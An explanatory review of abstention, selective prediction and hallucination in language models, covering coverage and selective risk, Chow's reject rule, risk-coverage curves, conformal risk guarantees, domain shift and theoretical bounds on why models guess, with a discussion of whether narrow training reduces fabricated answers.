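# Abstention and selective prediction in language models, and whether narrow training reduces hallucination

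## What abstention is and what counts as a narrow model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When asked a factual question, a model that lacks the answer can still produce one. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Abstention is when the model instead declines to answer, either because it lacks the answer or because the question has none.

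One way to make a system abstain is selective prediction, which gives each answer a confidence score and releases only the answers whose score passes a threshold. The score can be any number that ranks answers by how likely they are to be right. Another way is to train the model itself to decline. A separate proposal is to train a model mainly on one field, such as medicine or law, in the hope that it will make up less about that field. This is hard to test because researchers count hallucinations in several ways and use "narrow" for several kinds of system.

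### How a model comes to answer without knowing

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as exposing the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model, the examples are text, mostly from the web. At each position in a text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the word that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly.

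Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and the procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. The rewards can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

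Pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that a model learns from fluent text how such text tends to continue. Errors in spelling and bracket matching become less common as models grow, because both follow rules. A stranger's birthday follows no rule, so the model can't infer the date if it is missing from the training text, yet it has learned very well that a sentence about a birthday contains a date. OpenAI compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, which no amount of skill at reading photographs would make possible.

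In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials do not match the letters. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three chatbots could have declined to answer or asked for context, but none did. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for biologists, explains that a model predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts, so fluency is not evidence of knowledge.

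### Abstention and its neighbours

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and examines the decision from three perspectives. The first is the query, which may be ambiguous or incomplete, or ask for something nobody could know. The second is the model's knowledge, since a question can have an answer that this model is unlikely to get right. The third is human values, which weigh against answering when a reply would endanger safety, privacy or fairness, or when someone asks the model for personal opinions.

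The framework also has a formal version. For a query *x* and a candidate reply *y*, a function *a*(*x*) measures how answerable the query is, *c*(*x*, *y*) measures the model's confidence in the reply, and *h*(*x*, *y*) measures how well the query and reply accord with human values. Each score runs from 0 to 1. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers fully if all are 1. For all other cases, the designer decides how to combine the scores, for example with a weighted average or a cut-off. "Who was the president?" scores low on *a* because it names neither a country nor a year. A question about an obscure official's birthday scores low on *c*. A request for a working poison recipe might score high on *a* and *c* but 0 on *h*.

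The poison example shows why safety refusal needs its own term. A model that declines a request as harmful may know the full answer, so the refusal is not evidence of whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge. A study that counted safety refusals as abstentions would overstate how often a heavily guarded model declines because it doesn't know the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes refusals based on policy, safety or copyright.

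The line may be less clear inside the models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a "direction" matching each of the survey's three perspectives, meaning a pattern in a model's internal activity that makes the model more or less likely to decline when researchers strengthen or weaken it. It found one for each perspective, and the three partly overlapped. Safety training might therefore also change how often a model admits ignorance, but the paper did not test this, and it covered only two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

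Even with safety refusals out of the way, "questions a model should decline" is a mixed group. Kirichenko and colleagues list six situations:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise, so the right response is to reject the assumption;
- the facts may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- the context leaves out a necessary detail, as when an owner asks how much of a drug prescribed per kilogram to give a dog and never mentions the dog's weight;
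- the user's intention is unclear.

The list does not include ordinary ignorance, where the fact is on record but the model never learned it. A model could do well on all six and still invent the holding of an obscure court case.

Hedged replies are harder to classify. *AbstentionBench* treats a reply that communicates uncertainty or caveats as an abstention. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that answer physics questions about videos, instructs its grader to count a hedged reply as an answer if it commits to one, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left." Wen and colleagues would call such a reply partial abstention. The *TRAPSBench* rule suits the study of hallucination better, because a hedged claim is still right or wrong and the user may still act on it. However, the rule discards the information in the hedge, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same loss in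 their own division of replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining.

A clarifying question is different again, because the user's reply may make an answer possible. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, counted clarifying questions separately from answers and refusals. They put 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models of the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 era. The models nearly always answered directly. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Some of this apparent success came from a general tendency to label questions ambiguous, because the same models did worse at recognising clear ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 specialist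 questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, instead counts a request for more context as "not attempted", together with "I don't know".

A model can decline to answer and still say something false. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that do not exist. Researchers read 64 replies in which a model had properly abstained and found false information in 17.2% of them, usually about a related concept that the model had brought up to be helpful.

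### Coverage, risk and the trouble with "hallucination rate"

Two quantities describe a system that may decline. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers a set *A* out of *N* questions, then, in the notation of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*,

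coverage = |*A*| / *N*  and  selective risk = (wrong answers in *A*) / |*A*|.

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if the score tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. In the standard example, which *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* takes from earlier work by Dawid, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Good calibration alone does not make a score useful for abstaining. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its score does not help identify which questions to decline.

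Over-abstention is declining questions that the model would have answered correctly. Measuring it requires making the model answer anyway and checking the result, so many studies use a substitute. One formula that Wen and colleagues collect is the share of answerable questions that the system declined, whether or not its answers would have been right. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, describes Claude Sonnet 4, which declined 49.40% of the questions, and GPT-oss-20B, which declined 55.93%, as over-abstaining. The models were often unhelpful by these figures, but they were judging well if most of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

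Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 40 right, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 50% |
| Right minus wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered (selective risk) | 33% (30 of 90) | 20% (10 of 50) |
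| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% (30 of 40) | 17% (10 of 60) |

A and B tie when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, but only because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. If a wrong answer loses three times as many, A scores −30 and B scores 10; if it loses half as many, A leads by 45 to 35. The size of this penalty also determines where a confidence threshold should lie. The Omniscience Index of Jackson and colleagues is a right-minus-wrong score, and they point out that a model that declined every question would score zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested.

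The last three rows all measure wrong answers, but they differ on how much worse A is. Its rate is three times B's by the first, less than twice B's by selective risk, and four and a half times B's by the last. Studies use the name "hallucination rate" for more than one of these measures. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions. Jackson and colleagues divide them by the questions the model failed to get fully right, and *MedMemoryBench* (2026) does the same in a medical test of AI systems with memory. This last rate is useful for estimating how often a model answers when it should have declined, but a reader who takes it for the chance that a given answer is false will badly misjudge the model.

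The choice of denominator changes real results just as much. On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The two models' errors are 26% and 75% of all questions, 54% and 76% of the answers they gave (the selective risk), and 33% and 99% of the questions they did not answer correctly.

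Measured hallucination rates also depend on the choice of questions. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented species names, allowed "NA" as a reply, and counted every substantive answer as a hallucination. Rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%, and GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names. In *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81%. These results are compatible because the first test used names that do not exist, while *AA-Omniscience* uses difficult questions with real answers and excludes the 39% that GPT-5 got right from the denominator. GPT-5 answered about 49% of all the *AA-Omniscience* questions incorrectly.

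Figures from different studies can therefore be compared only if the definitions and questions match. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently. If a study reports how many answers were right, wrong and withheld, readers can at least calculate the rate they need.

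Even with matching definitions, the table doesn't show which model is better at deciding when to decline. Model B has the lower selective risk, but it also answers far fewer questions. Suppose A answered only the 50 questions on which it was most confident. It would get none wrong if its confidence score were perfect, and about 17 wrong if the score were worthless. B's 10 errors fall between these, so A could do better or worse than B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison of abstention has to hold coverage fixed.

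### Three things called narrow

People apply "narrow", "specialised" and "domain-specific" to systems that become specialised at different stages of training. Developers pretrain a selected-corpus model mainly on chosen text, such as scientific papers or textbooks, instead of a broad sample of the web. A domain-adapted model begins as a general model and is then trained further on text or examples from one field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general-purpose model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Such a model keeps much of what the general model learned, and may also keep its tendency to guess.

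A domain product is a service for one profession, such as a legal research assistant. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, web access and other components to a model. A legal or medical product often has a general model answer from documents fetched from a specialist collection (retrieval grounding). Such a product may involve no narrow training, so if it hallucinates less than a general chatbot, the documents could be the whole reason.

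So the three kinds of system provide different evidence. Comparing a domain-adapted model with the general model it came from isolates the effect of the extra training fairly well. A selected-corpus model rarely has a web-trained counterpart of the same size and design, so its results are harder to attribute to its training data. With a product, the model, documents, instructions and interface all vary at once.

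### Why narrow training might help, and why it might not

Narrow training might reduce hallucination in two ways. First, a collection of vetted papers should contain fewer falsehoods than the web. Kalai and colleagues accept that falsehoods in training data can cause hallucinations, but they argue that a model pretrained on error-free text would still tend to hallucinate, so cleaner text could at best remove part of the problem. Second, a narrow model has fewer subjects to learn, which might leave a model of a given size more room for the details of its own field.

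Another hope is that narrow models will have clearer limits. OpenAI observes that a small model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer would be. This suggests that a medical model might easily decline a question about maritime law. It would still have to make the harder judgment on medical questions, which are mostly what its users will ask.

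The case for general training is that questions in one field can require knowledge from others. A question about a drug trial may require statistics, chemistry or the meaning of an abbreviation. Jackson and colleagues argue that even models that can search need this broader knowledge, because they have to interpret the context and the acronyms before they can search for the right thing. Broad training may also improve reasoning, which should help a model detect that an answer does not fit the facts in the question.

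General models also receive more money and effort. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Few makers of specialist models can match that work, which may matter more for abstention than the choice of training text. In a survey of methods for improving abstention, Wen and colleagues found none that acted during pretraining.

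These hypotheses lead to different predictions. If cleaner text and a smaller range of subjects matter more, a narrow model should have lower selective risk than a general one at the same coverage on questions in its own field. If knowledge, reasoning and post-training matter more, the general model should have lower risk on those questions. Clearer limits would mainly make a model abstain more often on questions outside its field, and it could still invent answers to questions within it.

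## Theory of when a model should answer

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* lies between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than *t*, so the model should abstain when *p* is lower. With *t* = 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, and the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and the model should answer only if it has a better than three in four chance of being right. An answer that is 60% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on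 average under the smaller penalty and loses 0.6 under the larger one. With no penalty, *t* is 0 and any guess that might be right raises the expected score, which is one proposed reason why models guess.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and described the optimum rule for rejecting uncertain cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the usual form, which assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and *c* to a rejection. The system should reject when the probability of its most probable answer is at most 1 − *c*, which is the same rule with *c* = 1 − *t*. The value of *c* can differ between inputs, so a pharmacy's assistant might need 99% confidence to state a dose but only 60% to state the opening hours.

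Chow's rule assumes that the system knows *p*. Language models can only estimate it, using their internal probabilities, their stated confidence or the agreement among repeated answers. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data.

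The relative harms of errors and abstentions can be as hard to estimate as the probabilities. A hospital may be unable to say how many unanswered questions are as bad as one wrong dose. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three ways of stating the goal. A designer can set a penalty for abstaining, cap the selective risk and answer as many questions as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of system, which ranks inputs by their chance of error, answers those below a cut-off, and if necessary chooses at random among inputs exactly at the cut-off.

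A cap on selective risk allows some individual answers to be riskier than the cap. Suppose 80 questions each carry a 2% chance of error and 20 each carry a 15% chance. Answering all 100 gives an expected error rate of 4.6%, which satisfies a 5% cap, although a fifth of the answers are three times as risky as the cap. Under Chow's rule with *t* = 0.95, the model would decline to answer those 20 questions.

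### Ranking and the risk-coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the trade-off between coverage and selective risk. Each threshold gives a value for both, and these pairs form the risk-coverage curve. At one end of the curve, the system answers every input and has its ordinary error rate. At the other end it makes no errors, but El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that guaranteeing this can require the system to decline every input, even with simple classifiers and noise-free data.

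The shape of the curve between its ends depends on how well the confidence score ranks the answers. In the table below, a model answered ten questions and got seven right. Two scores, X and Y, rank the same ten answers from most to least confident. In each row, the model releases one more answer.

| Answers released | Score X: answer added | Score X: selective risk | Score Y: answer added | Score Y: selective risk |
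|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0% | wrong | 50% |
| 3 | right | 0% | right | 33% |
| 4 | right | 0% | right | 25% |
| 5 | right | 0% | wrong | 40% |
| 6 | wrong | 17% | right | 33% |
| 7 | right | 14% | right | 29% |
| 8 | right | 13% | right | 25% |
| 9 | wrong | 22% | wrong | 33% |
| 10 | wrong | 30% | right | 30% |

A perfect ranking would put all seven right answers first. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this ideal as its benchmark. For a model with overall accuracy *a*, the best possible accuracy on released answers is 100% up to a coverage of *a*, and *a* divided by the coverage beyond that. Score X comes close to this ideal. Score Y does about as well as shuffling the answers, which would give an expected risk of 30% at every coverage.

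The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes the curve in one number. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked at random. In the table, averaging the ten risks gives 9.6% for X, 29.9% for Y and 6.5% for a perfect ranking. The area also depends on accuracy, so a model that is wrong less often has a smaller area even if its score is uninformative. Subtracting the area of the perfect ranking corrects for much of this, and leaves 3.1 points for X and 23.4 for Y.

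These calculations used only the order of the scores, not their values. If X had assigned 99% to its first answer, 98% to its second and so on down to 90%, it would be badly overconfident but would still select well. A score of 70% on every question, like the uniform 60% score described earlier, is perfectly calibrated but gives no ranking. With a penalty of 3 points, applying Chow's rule to this score means declining all ten questions and earning nothing, while releasing X's first five answers earns 5 points.

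For the same reason, better calibration often does little to improve abstention. Rabanser and Papernot point out that an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same questions above the cut-off at any given coverage. Sorting scores into a few bins can make selection worse, because it becomes random among answers tied in the same bin. They tested several methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, improved calibration but left selection largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the answers, brought the largest improvement.

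They also describe a way to test whether a ranking can improve, which is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking is missing useful information. Most of their experiments used images, but the argument about ranking applies equally to text.

### From a threshold to a guarantee

Even with a good ranking, developers still have to choose a cut-off. They can do this by running the finished system on a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers that played no part in training. If 300 calibration questions pass a given cut-off and the system gets 12 of them wrong, the observed selective risk is 4%. The true risk on future questions could be higher, because the system may have done unusually well on these 300 by chance.

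Two standard formulas turn the observed figure into an upper bound that holds with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin that depends only on the number of accepted questions:

12/300 + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 300)) ≈ 4% + 7.1% ≈ 11%.

The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is about 6.4%. If the true error rate were 6.4%, a sample of 300 would contain 12 or fewer errors only 5% of the time, and less often at any higher rate. Hoeffding's margin is wider because the inequality applies to any quantity between 0 and 1 and does not account for the measured error rate varying less from sample to sample when errors are rare.

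Neither bound certifies a limit of 5%, although the observed risk is below it. The exact bound would certify 5% only with 8 or fewer errors among the 300 answers, and even with no errors it would certify no limit lower than about 1%. With 3,000 accepted questions and the same 4% observed risk, the margin is narrower and the exact bound falls below 5%.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply both bounds to language models. They compute the upper bound on selective risk for each candidate threshold, then keep the threshold that accepts the most answers with its bound within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, they report the limit as unattainable. They tested seven models on 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge dataset, with a limit of 5%, Hoeffding's bound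 yielded no qualifying threshold for Qwen2.5-14B in any split. The exact bound yielded one in every split, and the model then answered 62% of the questions and got 4.0% of those wrong, compared with 8.8% when it answered every question.

### The cost of trying many thresholds

The 95% confidence applies to a threshold that the developer chose in advance. Trying 20 thresholds and keeping the one that looks best raises the chance of choosing one that passed by luck. If all 20 were too risky and each had a 5% chance of passing anyway, at least one would pass 64% of the time in independent tests. The real figure is lower because the thresholds share most of their questions, but it can still be well above 5%.

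The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test must pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025. In the calibration example, this raises the exact bound from 6.4% to 8.3% and Hoeffding's from 11% to 14%. The correction works however much the tests overlap, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

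An earlier method needs a smaller correction because it tests fewer thresholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, sort the calibration examples by confidence and search for a threshold by repeated halving, so about 5,000 examples require only 13 tests. They call the method selection with guaranteed risk and use the exact binomial bound at each step. On CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten categories, they started from a network that was 93.5% accurate and allowed a 0.1% chance that the error rate would exceed the chosen limit. With a limit of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 2%, it answered 84.7% and got 1.5% of those wrong.

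Halving works reliably only if a stricter threshold always means a lower risk, and Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) object in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that this isn't always true. With score X in the table, for example, cutting the released answers from eight to six removes two right ones and raises the risk from 13% to 17%. The search can therefore end at a threshold that doesn't meet the risk limit, but it also outputs the bound for that threshold, so the user can see when this happens.

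Dong and Shinnou's proof applies the simple correction across a list of thresholds fixed in advance, but their published algorithm tries every score in the calibration set without correcting. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which allows each test the full 5% when the tests follow a preset order and stop at the first failure. The algorithm continues after a failure, so the theorem does not cover it. Its low error rates on the test halves are experimental evidence for it, but weaker support than a proof.

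Conformal abstention, the method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, avoids the problem by changing what it counts. It limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. A stricter threshold can only lower that share. If the calibration set has *n* questions and the system answers *W* of them wrongly, the method takes the lowest threshold for which

(*W* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

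If the 300 accepted questions in the example came from a calibration set of 500, the left side is 13/501, or 2.6%. The margin is small because the basic guarantee is weaker: it holds on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that violates the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability, but these require wider margins.

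A conformal limit caps wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the answers given, and this difference can matter more to a user than the margin. A system that answers a tenth of the questions and gets half of those wrong satisfies a limit of 5%. In one experiment, Google's Gemini Pro used a person's timetable to work out when they could have gone somewhere, with a limit of 10% and 3,200 calibration questions. When the score measured agreement among sampled answers, the model abstained on 11.7% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 8.2%. When the score was the probability the model had assigned to its own wording, it abstained on 21.9% and gave wrong answers to 8.4%. Both results are within the limit, but about 9% and 11% of the answers given were wrong. The second score ranked answers less well, so the model abstained nearly twice as often and the answers it gave were still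 less reliable.

This work belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a calibration set to provide guarantees for any model without retraining it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 papers that apply conformal prediction to language models and found none from before 2023.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees concern averages. In the calibration example, 270 of the 300 accepted questions might be routine, with 3 errors, and the other 30 unusual, with 9 errors. The overall risk would still be 4%, but it would be about 1% on the routine questions and 30% on the unusual ones. The certified figure therefore doesn't protect a user who asks an unusual question. Separate thresholds for each type of question would help, but each would need its own calibration data. With only 30 accepted questions of one type, the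 upper bound on risk is about 9.5% even if every answer is right.

The guarantee also depends on how the calibration answers were marked. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of the timetable answers by hand and found that a common measure of word overlap had misjudged 45 of them. Asking the language model to compare each answer with the reference cut the mistakes to 4. Dong and Shinnou count a TriviaQA answer as right if an automatic measure scores its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher. They therefore certify the rate of answers that score below 0.6, which may differ from the rate of false answers.

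A rarer problem arises when a limit is almost too strict to meet. The procedure is guaranteed to return a bad threshold only rarely, but if it rarely returns any threshold at all, many of those it does return can be bad ones that passed by luck. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the exact bound found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% limit in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%.

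Finally, the calibration questions and the future ones must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might arrive is equally likely. This condition holds when the calibration set is drawn at random from the questions users will keep asking, but not when exam questions are used to certify a chatbot for patients. The system must also stay the same, so a new version of the model needs a new calibration.

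### When the questions change

The guarantee can fail even if the model doesn't change. In the example, if unusual questions grew from 10% to 40% of those accepted and the error rate on each type stayed the same, the selective risk would rise from 4% to about 13%, twice the exact bound of 6.4%.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured the effect of such a change on a real system. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in accompanying Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an even mix of questions from SQuAD and from one of five other sets, which included questions about news articles and trivia questions paired with web text. When it answered every question, the model was right on 81% of the SQuAD questions and on 18% to 48% of the questions from the other sets.

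The model was less confident on the unfamiliar questions, but still too confident. When it assigned a probability of 0.6 to its answer, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. A single threshold therefore let through too many unfamiliar questions. To keep 80% of its answers right, the system could answer only 48% of the mixture, whereas a perfect ranking would have let it answer 75%.

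Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, much simpler model to predict the first one's errors from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Coverage at the same accuracy rose to 54% when this error predictor was trained only on SQuAD questions, and to 56% when it was also trained on questions from an unfamiliar set other than the one in the test. Training on some unfamiliar questions therefore helped with others, though most of the gap to the perfect ranking remained. Refusing every unfamiliar question would have worked poorly because the model could answer many of them correctly.

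When all the test questions came from one source, the model's own confidence did about as well as the error predictor. This is the best evidence here that abstention is easier in a tool confined to one domain. If a legal assistant receives much the same kinds of question every month, its developers can label a sample of real questions, set a threshold and expect the guarantee to last. A general chatbot receives questions about everything from recipes to tax law, and the mix can change at any time.

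Data can shift even within a single domain. Rabanser and Papernot tested a classifier that detects cancer in medical images on data from a different hospital system, and its selection of which cases to answer fell further below the ideal, although the task was the same. A new drug, a change in the law or a wave of untrained users could similarly worsen selection in a question-answering tool by changing the difficulty of the questions but not their subject. Developers would notice only if they kept labelling fresh samples.

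A stable domain also doesn't make confidence useful for detecting questions that have no answer. Kamath and colleagues tried to use confidence to identify questions that were written to look answerable but whose passage did not contain the answer. Their error predictor scored 54.0%, against 48.9% for always giving the more common verdict. A threshold calibrated on answerable questions may therefore help little with false-premise questions, including in law and medicine.

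Where the questions are stable, the benefit doesn't depend on how the model was trained. A general model placed behind the same legal tool would receive the same questions, and its developers could calibrate it on the same sample. Specialised training would add value only if it let the system answer more questions within the same limit on risk. Models can differ widely in how many questions they can answer within such a limit. With risk limited to 10% on CommonsenseQA, Dong and Shinnou's exact bound allowed Qwen2.5-14B to answer 87% of the questions and Vicuna-13B to answer 13%.

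## Theory of why models guess, and what it predicts for narrow training

Thresholds filter out wrong answers after a model has produced them. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech give two reasons why models produce so many. First, a model that learns to match its pretraining text closely also learns to state some falsehoods, even if the text contains none. Second, developers compare finished models on tests that mostly reward guessing. Neither reason gives us much cause to expect that training a model on a narrower subject will by itself make it guess less.

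### Writing valid text and recognising it

OpenAI starts from the idea that a model can't reliably write valid text if it can't tell valid text from invalid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the source of the training data, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test by labelling a text valid if it assigns the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. If |*V*| is the number of valid texts, then

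error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the shares of real text and of the model's own output that the model rates above the cut-off. Calibration here concerns the probabilities of whole texts, not any confidence the model states to a user.

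The factor of 2 appears in both kinds of test error. If the model gives a false text a probability above the cut-off of 1/|*E*|, it writes that text more than twice as often as the text appears in the test, where its share is 1/(2|*E*|). Now suppose the valid texts below the cut-off make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, 30% of its own output also falls below the cut-off. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid texts and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Nearly all of the 30% is therefore false, which is about twice the 15% of the test that the model got wrong.

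A model can do no better than chance on the test for birthdays missing from its training data, which means an error rate of at least 50%, and doubling that gives 100%.

A model could avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be badly calibrated, because real text is full of answers. Pretraining tends to correct such miscalibration. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions. On multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning made the match worse.

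### Facts that appear once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had earlier estimated how many falsehoods to expect about arbitrary facts, meaning facts that a model can't work out from any rule or pattern. They used a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and traced to Alan Turing.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, with 200 people mentioned once each and 80 people mentioned ten times each. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining statements never mention that person, because 200 of the 1,000 statements are about people who appear only once. The next statement from the same source should therefore be about somebody new roughly 20% of the time. A calibrated base model writes about new people as often as its source does. Its training data doesn't include their birthdays, and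 a random date is right one time in 365, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will be wrong.

The model makes its errors on people who are missing from the data. It can memorise the 200 birthdays it saw once, and their number matters only because it indicates how many others are likely to be missing. The 20% is a share of statements; 200 of the 280 people, or 71%, appear only once.

OpenAI's version of the bound allows for questions and for "I don't know" as a reply. If there are *N* training examples and a share *s* of them give an answer that appears only once, then with a probability of at least 99%,

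error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term subtracts only about half a percentage point. With *s* at 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19% for a billion examples and 8% for a million. For 100,000 examples it falls below zero and guarantees no minimum error rate, although the model may still err about 20% of the time. Many specialist collections could be too small for the bound to be of much use.

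The lower bound can't be much higher under the same conditions. OpenAI describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data and guesses at random on all other questions. For large *N*, this model's error rate is at most about *s*.

The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent samples from an unchanging source and that all of them are true. It also assumes that each question has a single right answer, unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that people ask about each subject as often as the training data mention it. Users who ask mostly about obscure people break this last assumption and should expect more errors. The theorem doesn't cover questions unlike anything in the training text. Kalai and Vempala's example is a request to complete "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion.

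Their original bound left out questions and abstentions. It also subtracted 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which leaves nothing of the bound. The bound works better for facts such as who ate what for lunch, where and when, because the false combinations far outnumber the true ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original framework also defines a fact as anything the source of the training text might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote something true that Wikipedia lacks.

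### Testing the bound

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 statements from the film database IMDb, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As Miao and Kearns changed how often facts were repeated to raise the share that appeared exactly once from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A slope of one half is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

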